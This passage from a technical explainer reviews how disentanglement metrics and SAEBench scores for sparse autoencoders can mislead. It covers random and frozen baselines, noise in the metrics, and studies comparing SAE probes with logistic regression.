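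Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n is above 0.1. This rule is rough because the formula depends on m and n separately. At a ratio of 0.1, the formula gives 0.21 for 10 codes and 100 samples, but only 0.04 for 1,000 codes and 10,000 samples. They also recommend a better check, which is to calculate the metric for random codes with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples. This check is especially important for language models, where one layer often has more activations than researchers have labelled examples.

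More data fixes this problem. With 1,000 codes, going from 100 samples to 10,000 lowers the chance score from 0.37 to 0.04. But the mixed codes above, with ρ at 0.9, would still have an MCC of 0.98 with a billion samples, because more data doesn't remove the correlation between factors.

Joshi and colleagues call a metric misspecified for a setting if its assumptions don't match the factors or the codes. This mismatch makes its scores wrong even with unlimited data. A misspecified metric can be perfectly reliable, so repeating the measurement won't reveal the error. Researchers have to change the metric or make a different claim.

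### Choosing a metric

If the factors are independent and there are as many codes as factors, Joshi and colleagues consider all three metrics reliable, given enough samples. Otherwise, the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe recover every factor from the codes together? | R² | Doesn't show whether the factors are separate |
| Does each factor have its own code? | MCC | Too high if factors are correlated or samples are few, and ignores missing factors |
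| Does each code respond to only one factor? | DCI disentanglement | Can be high for mixed codes when there are many more codes than factors |
| Does a code respond to other factors once the intended one is fixed? | T-MEX | Needs many samples and depends on the statistical test |

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² is useful for checking whether information has been lost, but it can't replace MCC as evidence that the factors are separate. T-MEX comes closer to providing that evidence, although in their tests it also failed to detect redundant factors and was sensitive to the number of codes.

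### Trained networks with unknown factors

Joshi and colleagues didn't study how often these errors occur with trained encoders, whose codes may be much messier than ones built by formula. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) found that results on simulated and real data can differ greatly. They photographed coloured light through two polarising filters, controlling the brightness of three colours and the angles of both filters. For one training method, MCC was 0.891 on simulated images and 0.285 on real photographs with the same settings. The factors were equally correlated in both cases, so correlation can't explain the drop. They think the method was sensitive to noise in the real images.

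Language models have no agreed list of factors, but researchers can test concepts they already know. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested concepts such as sentiment and tense, using features found by probes and sparse autoencoders. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. A high DCI disentanglement score therefore might not mean that one concept can be changed without affecting others.

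When the true factors are unknown, researchers can still check whether different training runs produce the same representation. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish this consistency from agreement with the true factors. Consistency is weaker evidence, because every run might learn the same mixture of factors.

There may be more than one correct list of factors. In the circuit, current and voltage describe the state as completely as temperature and current do. A network with one code for current and one for voltage would have a perfect MCC against current and voltage, but a lower one against temperature and current.

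## Sparse autoencoders and the benchmark that ranks them

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find these features without labels. An SAE represents the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers rank the many designs of this diagnostic tool with a benchmark called SAEBench, whose scores also need validating.

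### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the Ws and bs are learned, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The numbers in z are the SAE's latents, and each column of W₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

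loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the latents multiplied by a constant λ, pushes most of the latents to zero.

Suppose a model has two activations, and an SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation vector (1.2, 1.6) perfectly as either 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. The latents add up to 2.8 in the first version and 2 in the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one latent. Researchers hope that such a latent stands for a single concept, like French text.

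Real SAEs are much larger. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per layer, and an SAE for one layer may have 73,728 latents, with perhaps 20 to 200 active at a time. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the largest few latents for each input, BatchTopK applies this limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each one to reconstruct the activations on its own.

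A low loss doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. With enough latents, an SAE could give every input its own and reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. Sparsity can also distort concepts. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both on a text about pigs. It can activate just one if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. This is called feature absorption, and it can cause a latent for words starting with S to stay inactive on some of them for no apparent reason.

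### What SAEBench measures

Without a list of true features, researchers have to judge SAEs by proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for a quality nobody can observe directly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, used eight to compare over 200 SAEs of seven designs:

- *Loss recovered* replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text. It is 1 if predictions are as good as before and 0 if they are as bad as when the activations are all zero.
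- *Automated interpretability* has a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which other texts will.
- *Sparse probing* trains a linear probe for a known concept on only the one to five latents most associated with it.
- *Feature absorption* looks for latents that should respond to a word's first letter but fail on some words because other latents have taken over.
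- *RAVEL*, a test of causal editing, swaps latents between inputs to make the model believe, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still believing that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the first belief and at preserving the second.
- *Unlearning* suppresses latents associated with hazardous biology and checks that the model forgets that subject but not others.
- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR)* starts with a biased probe, such as one for profession that also relies on gender. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
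- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)* deletes the latents most relevant to one class, such as one profession, and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at typical sparsity levels, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability, but in most designs they made concepts harder to isolate. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary. They also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

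SAEBench scores can be used to rank SAEs, which requires score differences larger than the noise. They can also serve as evidence that an SAE has found features the model really has, which requires comparing its scores with those of SAEs that haven't found such features.

### SAEs with known features and SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions were known. They made each 100-dimensional activation vector by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, then counted how many true directions closely matched at least one latent.

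When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and it didn't show which design had found the most.

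On real activations there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

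The best handicapped version nearly matched the trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures don't all come from the same version, however. The fuller results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B are less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
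|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE on causal editing, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a real feature orthogonal to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 to such a feature. Causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64, so most of the score survived with much less learning.

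The autoencoder with the fully frozen decoder did much worse at causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always preserve the belief that should stay the same but never change the one that should change. A score of 0.55 is therefore poor, while 0.72 is good. This autoencoder's success at sparse probing is less surprising, because sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, and the encoder was trained normally.

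Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than handicapped ones on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Training therefore improves the scores, but SAEs with random parts can also score well, which weakens the case that a good score means an SAE has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design report how much it outperforms the handicapped versions on every metric.

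They go too far in inferring that TopK's success at finding artificial features doesn't carry over to real models. Their evidence is that TopK's handicapped versions also scored well on real activations, but if these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, they can't show that TopK missed them. TopK also recovered features best in a second artificial test with more realistic correlations.

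A harsher control randomises the whole SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and adjusted its threshold to keep the same number of latents active. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, interpretability from 0.79 to 0.69, and sparse probing with five latents from 0.86 to 0.74. The metrics can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. But without the random score for comparison, readers could easily mistake a sparse probing score of 0.74 for a weak but meaningful result.

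### SAEs trained on random language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In many settings, especially with larger models, SAE latents from random models were about as interpretable as those from trained models. As a control, they also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and interpretability fell to about chance.

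The latents from random models may be interpretable because random weights don't erase the words in the input. An SAE can still learn a latent for the word "bank", which a language model can describe accurately. To test for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. In random models, latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. A high interpretability score is evidence that people can describe what activates a latent, but not that the model learned anything in training. The spread over tokens is better evidence of learning, though Heap and colleagues don't regard it as a direct measure of abstraction.

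### Can SAEBench tell two SAEs apart?

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited it as a ranking tool. He proposed that a good metric should:

1. agree with an SAE's true quality where that is known;
2. rise as the SAE trains;
3. give nearly the same score when repeated with a new random seed;
4. separate SAEs by more than its own noise;
5. rank SAEs in the same order under settings that should be interchangeable.

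He used three kinds of test to check five of the original metrics and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

**Repeat runs.** Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If one run has standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation √2 × s. To be 95% confident that two SAEs differ, the gap would normally have to be 1.96 times that. Because s is itself an estimate from only five runs, the multiplier rises to 2.78, which gives

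minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so the scores of two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 for the SAEs to be told apart from single runs. Scores of 0.72 and 0.74, for example, are too close.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
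| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With 113 datasets, a gap of 0.02 would be clear. For TPP, the minimum is nearly as large as the score itself.

This noise also affects the comparison with frozen SAEs, since the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing is below 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which helps, but similar scores on a noisy metric are still weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

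**Training trajectories.** Chanin trained four quite different SAEs and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, which would suggest the SAEs were getting worse. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs, while TPP rose for all of them. A falling score doesn't prove that the metric is faulty, because longer training could make concepts harder to isolate, for example through absorption.

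He then trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, three times each. This is closer to what developers do, since most progress comes from small changes. Only seven of 34 scores varied enough between the four versions to rule out chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the other scores, including sparse probing with one latent, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. The metrics' rankings agreed moderately for the four very different SAEs (an average correlation of 0.44), but hardly at all for the similar ones (0.08).

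**Known features.** The last test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and measured their true quality in two ways. One was a version of the mean correlation coefficient from the previous section, which here compares the latents' directions with the true ones. Its rank correlations with the benchmark scores were:

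| Metric | Standard setting | 500 latents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.49 | – |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.87 for combinations of features. But accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, which left little room to rank the good ones. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although its results otherwise look acceptable at its standard setting. On variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

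Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five metrics, including these two, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked. Its results on absorption and RAVEL still support it. The interpretability and RAVEL metrics need real language, so this test couldn't check them against known features.

### SAEs against simpler tools

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification datasets, including one for detecting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained probes on the SAE latents that differed most between the two classes and compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

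The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have overstated how well SAEs perform. With plenty of balanced data, this person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

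The researchers expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, where a few meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. But SAE probes gave no average improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong or the test data came from a different source, validation scores were unreliable, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but much less well in French translation (0.64), because it responded mainly to the English words.

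A weak baseline can hide such failures. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, their SAE probes beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, so better scores on proxy metrics had not clearly led to better probes.

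Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. Probes on five or more SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalised less well, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though they didn't abandon SAEs or call them useless.

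### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Samuel Marks, another co-author of SAEBench, replied that these experiments don't really test SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, he argued, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than one that uses everything. In his view, the experiments tested the broader hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that slightly worse performance would have been fine, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. He added that he had also changed his mind because of other failed applications and known defects such as absorption.

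Marks is right that the probing results are good evidence against using current SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether the latents match the model's concepts. He would prefer to test SAEs on problems where people can't get the labels they need. For example, someone who knows that a profession classifier relies on gender could read the descriptions of its latents and delete the gendered ones, without any data labelled by gender. SCR is an automated version of this idea. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

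Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. The probing studies all started with a labelled concept, and with enough labels it is natural to train a probe directly. If nobody has identified the concept yet, there are no labels to train a probe on.

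Researchers who use SAEs for discovery also don't need to assume that a latent is one of the model's true features, because they can test the hypothesis it suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two fairly well (AUROC 0.82) but responded mainly to punctuation. When they looked at the texts, they found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The DeepMind team likewise used SAEs to find formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts.

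These examples show that SAEs can suggest useful hypotheses, but not that they do so better than other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same clue by running their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most to punctuation. That method can't replace SAEs when there are no labels to train the classifier. A fairer comparison would give SAEs and other unsupervised methods, such as clustering, the same unlabelled data and count how many of their suggestions hold up on new data. None of SAEBench's eight metrics measures this.
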